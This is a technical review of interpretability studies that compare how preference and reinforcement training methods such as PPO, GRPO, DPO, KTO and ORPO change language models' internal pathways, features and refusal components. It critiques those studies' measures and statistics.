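Zhang and colleagues calculated each model's loss on its own answers as the average negative log-probability of the tokens. They kept only problems that both models in a pair had solved, with answers of similar length, and drew 100 pairs of answers for each setting. To save memory, they used only the start of each answer, up to 3%, 10%, 30% or 50% of the average length.

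This choice of loss affects what the edge scores mean. When a model samples from its own probabilities, the gradient of the sampled token's log-probability averages to zero, so an edge's score should be positive on some answers and negative on others. The score's absolute size reflects how sensitive the model's choice of words is to that edge, not how much the edge helps solve the problem.

The published numbers partly fit this reading. An average of independent random terms shrinks with the square root of their number, so using 50% of an answer instead of 3% should make the scores about 4.1 times smaller. For DeepSeek-Math before GRPO, the average score on MATH fell by a factor of 4.1, from 0.00229 to 0.00056. The other models follow the rule less closely.

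### Three measures

The edge scores for answer $k$ form a table $W^{(k)}$ with $n_o$ rows and $n_i$ columns. Activation intensity is the average absolute score over all $n$ answers:

$$\text{intensity}=\frac{1}{n\,n_o\,n_i}\sum_{k,o,i}\big|W^{(k)}_{oi}\big|$$

Information complexity is the entropy of a histogram of all these absolute scores:

$$\text{complexity}=-\sum_b p_b\log p_b$$

where $p_b$ is the share of scores in bin $b$. If 98% of the scores fall into one bin and 2% into another, the complexity is 0.10. A split of 90% and 10% gives 0.33. Most of the reported values lie between 0.1 and 0.4, so nearly all scores must fall into very few bins.

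The complexity formula measures how varied the edge scores are, although Zhang and colleagues interpret higher complexity as more diverse pathways. If 1,000 edges were all equally strong, they would share one bin and the complexity would be zero, even though the information would be spread across them as evenly as possible. The measure may also be fragile. If the bins cover the range from zero to the largest score, a single extreme edge can push all the others into one bin.

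Distribution kurtosis measures how far rare, extreme scores dominate. For each answer it is

$$\text{kurtosis}=\frac{\mathrm{mean}\big[(W-\mu)^4\big]}{\mathrm{mean}\big[(W-\mu)^2\big]^2}-3$$

where $\mu$ is the average score, and the reported value is the mean over answers. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of zero. If a share $q$ of the edges have scores of +1 or −1, equally often, and the rest have zero, the kurtosis is $1/q-3$. A fall from 357 to 223 would then mean that one edge in 226 is active instead of one in 360.

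### Results for the four pairs

The DeepSeek-Math model was trained with GRPO and the Mistral model with PPO, using a reward model that scored each step of a solution. Mukherjee and colleagues had counted the changed weights in the same two models. The third pair starts from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, and adds GRPO on mathematics and code. The fourth is a Qwen2.5 model before and after DPO. The table shows each measure before and after training, computed over the first 10% of the average answer length. Intensities are in thousandths.

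| Pair | Problems | Intensity | Complexity | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math, GRPO | MATH | 1.10 → 1.31 | 0.172 → 0.247 | 357 → 223 |
| | GSM8K | 1.43 → 1.50 | 0.150 → 0.230 | 457 → 279 |
| Mistral, PPO | MATH | 0.676 → 0.771 | 0.141 → 0.209 | 451 → 307 |
| | GSM8K | 0.590 → 0.659 | 0.084 → 0.149 | 421 → 307 |
| Distilled Qwen, GRPO | MATH | 0.451 → 0.559 | 0.111 → 0.196 | 1,270 → 920 |
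| | GSM8K | 0.671 → 0.772 | 0.160 → 0.264 | 766 → 560 |
| Qwen2.5, DPO | MATH | 0.695 → 0.690 | 0.160 → 0.134 | 544 → 483 |
| | GSM8K | 1.13 → 1.13 | 0.164 → 0.180 | 522 → 453 |

Zhang and colleagues also used a third set of problems, College Math. Across all three sets and every answer length tested, intensity rose in all 12 comparisons for the Mistral pair and in all six for distilled Qwen, which had fewer comparisons because longer excerpts exceeded the available memory. For DeepSeek-Math, it rose in only eight of 12. Three of the four exceptions were on College Math, where intensity fell slightly at every length except the longest.

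The DPO pair has 11 comparisons, because the longest excerpt on MATH is missing. Intensity rose in three, stayed the same in one and fell in seven, always by less than 5%. Complexity rose in six, including all four on GSM8K. Kurtosis, however, fell in all 11. The drops in the table are smaller than for the other pairs (11% and 13%, compared with 27% to 39%), so by this measure DPO had a weaker version of the same effect.

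PPO also had exceptions with the shortest excerpts, where complexity fell and kurtosis rose on both MATH and GSM8K. At that length, intensity on MATH before PPO was about 1/700 of its value at the next length. This may be because the Mistral models begin their answers with words they predict with near certainty, which would leave hardly any gradient to measure.

### Does the difference come from DPO?

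Zhang and colleagues attribute the contrast to sampling, arguing that PPO and GRPO can activate more pathways because they keep generating new answers. But they say their DPO model was trained with iterative DPO, and they cite the Online-DPO-R1 project for it. Iterative DPO normally generates new answers between rounds, so this model is a poor example of offline training.

The DPO pair also differs from the others in its starting model, data and training settings, any of which could explain its smaller changes. An average over all edges might miss a change concentrated in late layers, where Nikolich and colleagues found that DPO's representations differed most from those of other offline losses.

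The internal changes also do not correspond to the improvement in mathematics. DPO raised accuracy on MATH by 6.9 points, from 75.7% to 82.6%, while GRPO added 6.4 points in DeepSeek-Math and PPO added 3.5 in Mistral. If better reasoning required higher intensity, the DPO model should have improved less.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the internal changes cause the improvement by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K with a variant of GRPO at two sampling temperatures, which control how random the generated answers are. Accuracy reached 51.2% at a temperature of 0.6 but stalled at around 36.5% at 1.0. Intensity and complexity also rose more in the middle of training at 0.6. This doesn't establish causation, because temperature changes the training answers, and better answers could improve accuracy and change the edge scores independently. The experiment does show that the three measures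 can differ considerably between two runs of the same algorithm.

### Repeating the measurements

In *Control-Diverse Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the three measures to Qwen2.5-7B after GRPO training on mathematics, code and logic, with and without a KL penalty. Intensity rose and kurtosis fell for every trained model and dataset. Because these models come from the same family as the DPO pair, model family alone probably doesn't explain why intensity stayed flat after DPO.

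Complexity was unstable. On MBPP, a programming test, it fell from 0.255 to 0.020 after GRPO with a KL penalty, even though the model had improved at programming. Tan and colleagues also object that a strong connection may not affect the reward. They instead measured how the log-probability of verified correct answers changes when each block's output is scaled. This is a better target than the log-probability of the model's own output, but the result is still a gradient estimate. They included no PPO or DPO runs.

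In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) compared SFT and GRPO on the same dataset, starting from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They averaged the gradient along the path between two activations instead of taking it at one point, which would give the correct 0.26 in the one-number example. With SFT, many new attention heads joined the most important connections and stayed there. With GRPO, only a few did, and their number rose and fell with the reward. Average strength can rise across existing edges without many new heads entering the top ranks, so this result can be consistent with the claim that reinforcement learning engages more pathways, although the two seem to conflict.

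Park and colleagues also tested the heads they had found by switching them off or reducing their activity. Switching off about ten of the new SFT heads reduced scores sharply, often to near zero. In the model before GRPO training, halving the activity of the heads that GRPO later recruited lowered the score on 30 competition problems from four correct answers to one (13.3% to 3.3%), but raised the score on MATH from 56% to 63%. The heads therefore affect the answers, but don't always improve them. Switching off heads can also do general damage. In a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing heads linked to trivia questions reduced all four reasoning scores to zero.

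### Variation between runs

A single pair of models can't show whether a second training run would have changed the same connections. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, raise this problem for several studies, including the one by Zhang and colleagues. They trained Qwen3-1.7B repeatedly with SFT, DPO and GRPO, and recorded which internal features tended to be active together. They then measured the distance between each run's 10,000 strongest links between features and those of the starting model and of other runs. A distance of zero means the two sets are identical.

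| Method | Distance from the starting model | Distance between runs |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, 29 steps | 0.057–0.062 | 0.034–0.038 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.032–0.036 | 0.030–0.033 |
| GRPO, 100–300 steps | 0.034–0.039 | 0.035–0.039 |

SFT was the only method that moved the model clearly further from its starting point than the method's own runs were from each other. The GRPO runs were short and changed all weights, while the SFT and DPO runs used LoRA, so the table can't be used to rank GRPO against the others. SFT and DPO are more comparable because they ran for the same number of steps, and their distances from the starting point don't overlap. Building the same graph on a different type of GPU changed it about as much as changing the seed did.

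### Swapping attention between checkpoints

Transplanting part of one model's computation into another and checking whether the behavior transfers is a stronger test than comparing scores. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) did this in *Many Biases, One Circuit* with Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, which both went through DPO and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A misleading hint, such as a user suggesting a wrong option, raised the probability of that option more after the reinforcement learning stage than after DPO.

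They then ran each checkpoint with the other's attention patterns for the same prompt in six middle layers, and computed everything else with the checkpoint's own weights. The swap moved the effect of the hint 61% to 73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level. In a second round of controls, they swapped 20 random sets of six other layers in each model, and every set moved the effect by less than 30%. An earlier round of controls had failed in Tulu, where random sets that included one later layer worked about as well as the middle layers.

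This is direct evidence that changes in attention patterns cause much of the change in behavior. The second checkpoint had been trained with both DPO and reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't compare the two methods. The same swap would allow that comparison between two models trained separately from the same starting point, one with each method.

### What a matched experiment would need

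A matched experiment would train models with PPO, GRPO, offline DPO and online DPO, starting from the same SFT model and using the same problems and correctness checker. The preference pairs for offline DPO would come from the SFT model's own answers. Each method would need runs at several learning rates, so that researchers could compare models with similar accuracy and similar divergence from the SFT model.

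Repeated runs are also necessary. Chen and colleagues prove that if two training methods don't differ, the distances of their runs from the starting model fall into two separate ranges with probability at most

$$\frac{2\,n_1!\,n_2!}{(n_1+n_2)!}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of runs. With three runs each this is one in ten, and with four it is one in 35. Four runs per algorithm would therefore be a reasonable minimum.

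Researchers should also score every model on the same set of correct answers. Zhang and colleagues scored each model on its own answers, so a change in wording can look like a change in connections. Finally, researchers could check the linear estimates by removing a sample of edges one at a time. Testing 100 edges on 100 answers would take 10,000 forward passes per model, plus 100 with all edges intact.

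## Six preference algorithms compared by internal features

In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained three small models with each of six algorithms: PPO, DPO, SimPO, ORPO, GRPO and KTO. They report that human preferences become easier to read from a model's representations after KTO and GRPO, and change little in readability after PPO and SimPO. Preferences become harder to read after DPO and ORPO in two of the three models, which they attribute to DPO rotating features and ORPO weakening them. The gains after KTO and GRPO are too consistent to be chance, but the choice of algorithm may not explain them, because the runs also differed in learning rate, data and probably reward. The evidence that DPO rotates features and ORPO weakens them is much less convincing.

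### Eighteen training runs

Sinha and colleagues started with three models that could already follow instructions, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and trained each one once with each algorithm. They used versions of UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts with answers rated by a language model. Every run used LoRA of rank 16 on the four attention matrices and made one pass through its data.

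Other settings varied by algorithm. ORPO's learning rate was ten times that of DPO, SimPO and KTO. PPO used 8 examples per step, and the others used 32. PPO had a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05, while GRPO had none.

The paper doesn't name the reward model or rule that scored the answers in the PPO and GRPO runs. The GRPO settings include a weight of 1.0 for the chosen answer, a weight of 0.25 for the rejected one and a length penalty. This suggests that the reward compared the policy's answers with those in the dataset. The PPO settings contain nothing similar, so the two algorithms may have used different rewards.

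Five of the six algorithms hardly changed the models' scores on MT-Bench, a conversation test in which GPT-5.4-mini rated 80 turns per model. They moved a model's average by at most 0.29 points, which may be noise with so few turns. The sixth, ORPO, lowered Llama's average from 6.33 to 2.12 and Qwen's from 7.35 to 5.41, but SmolLM's only from 4.84 to 4.70.

### Linear probes

A linear probe tests whether a property can be read from a model's activations along a single direction. For each pair of answers, Sinha and colleagues recorded the residual stream at the last token, once after the chosen answer ($x_c$) and once after the rejected one ($x_r$). They then trained a weight vector $w$ for each layer to predict which answer was the chosen one:

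$$P(\text{first answer chosen})=\sigma\big(w\cdot(x_c-x_r)\big)$$

They also included every difference with its sign reversed and the opposite label, so the probe could not succeed by always favoring the first answer. The formula is the Bradley–Terry model with $w\cdot x$ as the reward, so the probe measures how well a simple reward function can be read from one layer. For example, if $w=(1,-0.5)$, $x_c=(2,1)$ and $x_r=(1,3)$, the difference is $(1,-2)$. Its product with $w$ is 2, so the probe gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.88.

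The appendix gives the final token of the prompt as the measurement point, which can't be literally true. Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so $x_c$ and $x_r$ would be identical there. The researchers presumably used the last token of the prompt and answer together.

They trained the probes on 10,000 pairs with five-fold cross-validation, so each pair was tested with a probe that wasn't trained on it. The table shows accuracy at each model's best layer.

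| Algorithm | Learning rate | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 84.4% | 89.0% | 76.6% |
| KTO | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 95.8% | 97.0% | 92.2% |
| GRPO | $1\times10^{-6}$ | 94.6% | 94.8% | 81.8% |
| PPO | $3\times10^{-6}$ | 84.7% | 89.0% | 76.6% |
| SimPO | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 84.6% | 89.1% | 76.6% |
| DPO | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 80.3% | 84.7% | 76.7% |
| ORPO | $5\times10^{-6}$ | 78.6% | 85.4% | 76.9% |

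With 10,000 pairs, each figure has a sampling error of about 0.4 points, so the drops after DPO and ORPO in Llama and Qwen are larger than the choice of test pairs would explain. Neither algorithm lowered accuracy in SmolLM. GRPO's gain also varied, from 10.2 points in Llama to 5.2 in SmolLM.

A higher score doesn't show that the model uses the information. The probe may also pick up something that correlates with preference, such as the length of the answer. Testing it on pairs of equal length would rule out length as the explanation.

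### Algorithm or training recipe?

Each combination was run only once, so the study can't directly measure how much two runs of the same algorithm would differ. The three models provide an indirect measure, since KTO ranked first and GRPO second in all of them. If the algorithms had no effect on the ranking, the probability of the same two taking the top places in the same order in all three models would be $(1/30)^2$, or one in 900.

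This makes chance an unlikely explanation, but the ranking could still come from settings that varied with the algorithm. The learning rate can't be the only cause, since KTO, SimPO and DPO used the same one and still ended up 15 points apart in Llama. The probe's data could also have influenced the ranking, as the choice of data strongly affected the earlier toxicity probes after DPO. Sinha and colleagues took the probe's pairs from the "corresponding" version of UltraFeedback, which may mean that the KTO probe used different examples from the DPO probe. They also don't report whether they kept these pairs out of the models' training data.

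The paper explains KTO's result by saying that its loss penalizes undesirable answers more heavily than it rewards desirable ones, but both kinds of answers had a weight of 1.0 in these runs. It explains GRPO's result by the way GRPO scores answers within a group. PPO left the probe's accuracy unchanged, but it also had a KL penalty, a different batch size, and perhaps a different reward. Running GRPO with PPO's penalty would show how much of the difference between the two comes from the penalty.

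Sinha and colleagues attribute the probe's lower accuracy after DPO and ORPO to losses that treat differences in log-probability as a stand-alone classification signal. They group SimPO with PPO and GRPO as methods that improve the policy iteratively. But SimPO is an offline method, and its loss is as much a classification loss as DPO's. Since SimPO left the probe's accuracy unchanged, it counts against their explanation. The resulting groups also differ from those in Zhang and colleagues' study of information flow, where PPO resembled GRPO.

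DPO and SimPO are the best-matched pair in the study. They used the same preference data, learning rate, batch size and LoRA settings, and differed mainly in the loss and the maximum text length (512 tokens for DPO and 1,024 for SimPO). A gap of about four points in two of the three models is a reasonable candidate for a signature, and a few more runs with different seeds would test it.

PPO and SimPO may seem to "preserve" the representations simply because the training hardly changed the models, whose accuracies are within 0.3 points of the starting models'. The paper gives neither the size of the weight updates nor the KL divergence from the starting model, so we can't rule this out.

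### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds one direction for one property that researchers have chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a large set of directions, called a dictionary, without labels. It is a small network that approximates each activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few of these directions:

$$x\approx b+\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j$$

Here $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, $f_j(x)$ is how active the feature is, and $b$ is a constant. Training minimizes the approximation error while keeping most activations at zero. Sinha and colleagues used BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest activations in each batch, an average of 64 per token. The method is based on the assumption that models store more concepts than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap, which makes single neurons hard to interpret. To find out what a feature represents, researchers usually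 look at the text that activates it most.

Sinha and colleagues tracked one feature per model, the one with the highest average activation in the starting model, and measured it after training with the same SAE. ORPO sharply reduced its activation in Llama and Qwen, but not in SmolLM. They report a 400% drop in Qwen, which is impossible for a quantity that can't go below zero. The feature still had the highest average activation in every trained model, so it is probably very general, and its decline is weak evidence of a change in how the model represents preferences.

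The SAE settings listed in the paper don't fit its results. A dictionary of 4,096 features can't contain the features the paper tracks, which are numbered 15132 in Llama, 10154 in SmolLM and 6910 in Qwen. Training on 200,000 tokens in batches of 2,048 takes about 98 steps, so a learning rate set to rise over the first 100 steps would never have reached its full value. The SAEs nevertheless explained between 71% and 98% of the variation in the activations, which would be surprisingly good after so little training. The listed settings may therefore be wrong.

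Depth is a more serious problem for the comparison. Sinha and colleagues analyzed each model at the layer where its probe worked best, which in Llama ranged from layer 11 to layer 25. They found that the total activation of all features was about four times as high after KTO and ORPO as after the other algorithms, and concluded that these two concentrate preferences in a few strong features. In Llama, however, the KTO and ORPO figures come from layers 24 and 25, and the others from layers 11 and 13. The residual stream usually grows with depth, so later layers would have larger activations anyway. The figures for Qwen follow the layer closely:

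| Layer | Qwen model | Total feature activation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | GRPO | 301 |
| 21 | SimPO | 311 |
| 22 | DPO | 362 |
| 22 | ORPO | 397 |
| 24 | Before training | 573 |
| 24 | KTO | 600 |

At layer 24, KTO's total is only 5% above the untrained model's. In the same table, Qwen's SAE reconstruction error fell after training with every listed algorithm except KTO, again probably because of the layer. This contradicts the paper's statement that training always makes activations harder for an SAE to reconstruct.

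### Crosscoders

Two separately trained SAEs have different dictionaries, which makes their features hard to match. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed training a single dictionary on two models at once. They called this a crosscoder and described their results as preliminary. On any text, each feature has one activation $f_j$ but a separate direction in each model:

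$$h^{\text{start}}\approx\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{start}},\qquad h^{\text{trained}}\approx\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{trained}}$$

The vectors $d_j$ are called decoder vectors, and $h$ is the activation vector of each model, leaving out constants. Comparing a feature's two decoder vectors shows how training changed it. Their lengths, or norms, give the trained model's share of the feature:

$$\rho_j=\frac{\|d_j^{\text{trained}}\|}{\|d_j^{\text{start}}\|+\|d_j^{\text{trained}}\|}$$

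A share near 0 means the feature exists only in the starting model, and a share near 1 means it is new. A share near 0.5 means both models have it with similar strength. The angle between the decoder vectors shows whether the feature still points the same way. If the vectors are $(3,4)$ and $(4,-3)$, both have length 5 and $\rho$ is 0.5, but their cosine similarity is 0, so the feature has rotated by 90 degrees. If the second vector is instead $(1.5,2)$, the direction is unchanged but the feature is half as strong, and $\rho$ is 0.33.

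Sinha and colleagues took their classes from Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, a study of models that process both images and text. Two of its authors also worked on the comparison of algorithms. It sorts shared features by cosine similarity:

| Cosine similarity of the decoder vectors | Class of shared feature |
|---|---|
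| 0.8 or more | aligned |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | intermediate |
| below 0.5 | redirected |
| below 0.5, and shorter than before | attenuated |

Under these definitions, a feature counts as attenuated only if it has rotated as well as weakened. Sinha and colleagues don't state their cut-offs for the angle, but if they used the same definitions, the contrast between rotation after DPO and weakening after ORPO is smaller than their description suggests.

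### How crosscoders invent new features

A crosscoder can report a feature as new when both models have it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, traced this error to the penalty that keeps the original crosscoder sparse. For each feature, the training loss includes the term

$$\lambda f_j\big(\|d_j^{\text{start}}\|+\|d_j^{\text{trained}}\|\big)$$

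where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty can remove a feature from one model entirely if the feature is weak there. In a simplified case, suppose that a feature has an activation of 1 and a true strength of $s$ in the starting model. The crosscoder then chooses the decoder length $d$ that minimizes $(s-d)^2+\lambda d$, which is $s-\lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda=0.4$, a strength of 1 becomes 0.8, but a strength of 0.15 becomes 0. If the feature is strong in the trained model, it now looks new. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

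The other error, called latent decoupling, splits a shared feature into two features, one for each model, that are active on the same text. The penalty is exactly the same for these two features as for one shared feature, so it does not favor a crosscoder that represents the concept with a single feature.

To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues tested how well each supposedly new feature explained the starting model's activations. They found the scaling factor $\beta$ that made the feature best fit those activations, did the same for the trained model, and divided the first factor by the second. A ratio near 0 means that the feature is new, while a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally. They applied this test, with a separate ratio for each error, to crosscoders comparing Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training. The original type of crosscoder had classed 3,176 features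 as new, and most of them failed the test.

They replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which limits how many features can be active but doesn't push decoder vectors towards zero. Using two separate features now takes up two of the limited places, instead of the one a shared feature would need. Most of the new features from this crosscoder passed the test. Adding the half with the highest relative norms to the starting model's activations closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions early in an answer, compared with 6% for the other half. The method still can't distinguish a feature that training created from an old one that training made active on different text.

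*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, addresses a related problem, which is that features belonging to one model often respond to many unrelated kinds of text. The dictionary has limited space and a shared feature reduces the error in both models, so a feature that helps only one model has to cover more to be worth including. The paper's remedy is to reserve a small part of the dictionary for features with identical decoder vectors in both models, and to penalize these features less so that they can absorb what the models have in common.

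Crosscoders can also miss real changes. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, found that standard crosscoders often miss the effects of narrow fine-tuning because small changes contribute little to the total error. They added a loss for predicting the difference between the two models' activations from non-shared features alone. In ten test models, crosscoders trained this way on about 200 million tokens recovered features that could strengthen or suppress the trained behavior.

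### Features after DPO and ORPO

Sinha and colleagues report that most features survived training under every algorithm, and that KTO and ORPO kept the largest share of features in common with the starting model. DPO rotated more of the shared features, and ORPO weakened many of them. PPO and SimPO gave similar distributions. Results also varied with the starting model. Qwen gained more new features than the others, while SmolLM kept its original features best.

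Their crosscoders use some of the known remedies, limiting the number of active features and reserving 6% of the dictionary for shared ones. But they also keep a small penalty on the decoder norms, which could bring back complete shrinkage. The paper cites Minder and colleagues but doesn't report running their test for false features.

The cut-offs between the classes are a bigger concern. For 17 of the 18 models, a feature counts as new if $\rho$ is above 0.5, so its decoder vector only has to be slightly longer in the trained model than in the starting one. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues required $\rho$ above 0.95, which means a vector more than 19 times as long. The exception among the 18 is Llama after ORPO, where the cut-off is 0.78 and the vector must be about 3.6 times as long. ORPO's high share of shared features in Llama may therefore reflect a broader definition of "shared". For the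 other 17 models, the listed lower limit for shared features is also higher than the upper limit, so no feature could meet both. Either the table contains an error or the classification worked differently from the description.

Between 94% and 97% of the features in each dictionary never became active, so few were left to classify. For Llama, whose dictionary has 24,576 features, this leaves roughly 800 to 1,200 active ones. That is fewer than the 1,475 or so reserved as shared, so many of the active features may be shared only because the crosscoder required them to be.

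The crosscoders also appear to have used only the last token of each prompt, before any answer. If so, they capture the model's state just before it writes an answer, while the probes capture its state after it has read one. Rotated features before the answer wouldn't explain why preferences became harder for the probes to detect after it.

There is also no baseline for the angles. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that cosine similarities between shared decoder vectors ranged from 1 to below zero in an ordinary comparison of a model before and after fine-tuning, so some rotation is normal. Training one crosscoder on two DPO runs with different seeds, and another on a DPO run and a SimPO run, would show whether DPO rotates features more than a change of seed does. Nikolich and colleagues found that DPO changes a model's weights in unusual output directions, which makes such a difference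 plausible, but they compared DPO mainly with SFT.

### ORPO and damage to the model

The changes after ORPO may be signs of a damaged model. ORPO lowered the probe's accuracy and weakened the tracked feature in Llama and Qwen, the two models whose MT-Bench scores also fell considerably. Neither change appeared in SmolLM, which still worked about as well as before.

Removing weights from a model, without any preference training, can rotate or weaken many of its shared features, much as Sinha and colleagues describe after DPO and ORPO. Elluru and colleagues removed half of the weights from the image-processing parts of two models, and both became less accurate at answering questions about images. In BLIP-VQA, the crosscoder classed 98% of the features as shared, but the average cosine similarity of their decoder vectors was only 0.10. In LLaVA, the figures were 92% and 0.47.

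Damage to the model doesn't explain every drop in the probe's accuracy, because DPO lowered accuracy by about as much as ORPO in Llama and Qwen without lowering either model's MT-Bench score. The high learning rate may have caused the damage in the ORPO runs, but the public ORPO model based on Mistral 7B was trained at an even higher rate, so something else may have gone wrong. Repeating the ORPO run on Llama with lower learning rates, and analyzing a version that keeps its MT-Bench score, would show whether ORPO still weakens features when it doesn't damage the model.

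## Refusal and use of context after different training

Comparing features can show that two trained models differ inside, but not whether the difference affects their behavior. Causal tests remove or replace an internal component while the model runs and measure how its answers change. When different algorithms teach the same behavior, these tests could show whether they all strengthen components the starting model already had or each install different ones. A study of how models use information in the prompt supports the first possibility. A study of refusal points to different components, but the most consistent difference in that study comes from the training data, not the algorithm.

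### Training a model to follow its prompt

Models sometimes answer from what they learned in training even when the prompt contradicts it. If the prompt says that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, a model may still place it in Paris. In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, Gupta and Gupta (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in nine ways (five with GRPO, three with SFT and one with DPO) and measured how often each model followed the prompt.

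The training data differed between methods. Four of the GRPO runs used ordinary questions and did not reward the model for accepting a false statement. In the main SFT run, 78% of the examples contained a conflict between the prompt and the model's memory, and DPO used 4,500 preference pairs from a dataset of such conflicts. DPO's larger gain is therefore not evidence that it is the better algorithm for this skill.

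In the main test, prompts contradicted 1,089 facts that the starting model knew. The table shows how often the models followed the prompt, counting only answers that gave either the prompt's version or the memorized one. The last column shows how many of the eight most important attention heads were the same as in the starting model.

| Training | Followed the prompt | Top heads in common |
|---|---|---|
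| None | 55.8% | – |
| GRPO, reward for correct answers | 56.9% | 8 of 8 |
| SFT without conflicts | 58.3% | 7 of 8 |
| SFT with conflicts | 62.0% | 7 of 8 |
| DPO | 64.6% | 7 of 8 |

On the kind of questions it had trained on, the DPO model improved much more, from 58.6% to 96.4%. The one GRPO run that rewarded following false statements gained only 0.8 points. GRPO's gains were probably small because, for 61.3% of the training questions, all eight sampled answers got the same reward, so their advantages were zero.

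To find the important heads, Gupta and Gupta switched off each of the model's 336 attention heads in turn and measured how far its preference for the prompt's answer fell. They repeated the search in six of the nine trained models. Two random sets of eight heads would share about 0.2 heads on average. The heads seem specific to this task. Switching off the starting model's top eight reversed its preference on 84.3% of the conflict questions but on 0.8% of the questions that tested recall of facts.

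This shows that all three algorithms left the important heads in place. It doesn't show that the improvement came from those heads, because SFT without conflicts also kept seven of the eight and barely improved the behavior.

### A direction that existed before training

Gupta and Gupta's second test examines the source of the improvement more directly. They took the starting model's average activation when it followed the prompt and subtracted its average activation when it followed its memory, which gave a direction in the residual stream. They then added this direction to the activations of several models or subtracted it from them. As a control, they did the same with random directions of equal length. The rates below come from a different set of questions and include answers that matched neither the prompt nor the model's memory.

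| Model | Change | Followed the prompt | With a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | direction added | 56.9% | 46.0% |
| DPO | direction subtracted | 42.5% | 70.1% |
| SFT with conflicts | direction subtracted | 26.7% | 67.2% |

Without intervention, the starting model followed the prompt on 46.7% of these questions and the DPO model on 75.9%. Adding the direction reproduced 35% of DPO's gain without training. Adding a larger amount reproduced 40%, and a still larger amount did worse. Most of DPO's gain must involve something besides this direction.

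The subtraction results are harder to interpret because both trained models fell below the starting model's level, so the intervention removed more than training had added. The subtracted vector was also large, about half the typical length of the residual stream vector, and subtracting it made the DPO model more likely to give neither answer. Subtracting the direction from the starting model too would show whether the trained models depend on it more.

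The direction itself hardly changed during training. Gupta and Gupta measured it again in four trained models and found cosine similarities with the original between 0.915 and 0.984. During a DPO run, the model's score rose from 57.7% to 93.2% in the first fifth of training, while the similarity stayed above 0.96.

Together, the tests make reuse the most plausible explanation for the gains from SFT and DPO. They provide little evidence about GRPO, which hardly changed the behavior. Each intervention used only one training run per model. In larger Qwen models and a Llama model, subtracting the direction lowered DPO's score by 16 to 20 points, although in Llama it worked at only one of the two layers tested.

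Gupta and Gupta also checked whether larger weight changes meant larger changes in behavior. Across ten trained models, the correlation was 0.54, which is not significant with so few models. The weights changed more in both SFT controls than in either DPO model, but the SFT controls' gains were smaller.

### Refusal after SFT, reasoning training and ORPO

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests. They used SFT, ORPO and reasoning-augmented SFT, in which the training answers explain why a request is safe or harmful before responding to it.

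They describe the data as matched, but the match is only partial. Both kinds of SFT used 16,000 ordinary requests and 4,000 from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so it used 11,179 prompts, apparently all from BeaverTails. That is nearly three times as many safety examples as SFT used, and perhaps no ordinary requests. ORPO also trained for about 260 steps, compared with about 470 for SFT, with the same batch size and three passes through the data.

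For the causal test, the researchers ran each model on a harmful request and replaced one component's activations with those from a harmless request. They measured the effect as

$$\text{effect}=\frac{L_{\text{replaced}}-L_{\text{harmful}}}{L_{\text{harmless}}-L_{\text{harmful}}}$$

where $L$ is the logit of the likeliest refusal word minus that of the likeliest compliant word. If $L$ is 4 for the harmful request, −2 for the harmless one and 1 after the replacement, the effect is $-3/(-6)=0.5$. A positive effect means that the component promotes refusal, and a negative one means that it works against it. The table shows the component with the largest effect in each model.

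| Model | SFT | Reasoning-augmented SFT | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | attention head, layer 30 | MLP, layer 31 | MLP, layer 29 |
| Gemma | MLP, layer 40 | MLP, layer 39 | MLP, layer 38 |
| Qwen | MLP, layer 32 | MLP, layer 31 | MLP, layer 32 |

Reasoning-augmented SFT gave different results from the other training methods in all three models. In Llama, one MLP had an effect of +0.90 on refusal. In Gemma and Qwen, the strongest MLP reduced refusal, with effects of −0.44 and −0.36. The direction that separates harmful from harmless requests also differed most after this training, while the directions after SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other.

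Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the training method, and not just the data, determines how a model refuses. But the most consistent difference in their study is between SFT and reasoning-augmented SFT, which have the same loss and differ only in the text of the training answers, so that difference is an effect of the data. The reasoning-trained Gemma and Qwen models also write out their reasoning before they answer, so part of the decision to refuse may happen earlier than in the other models.

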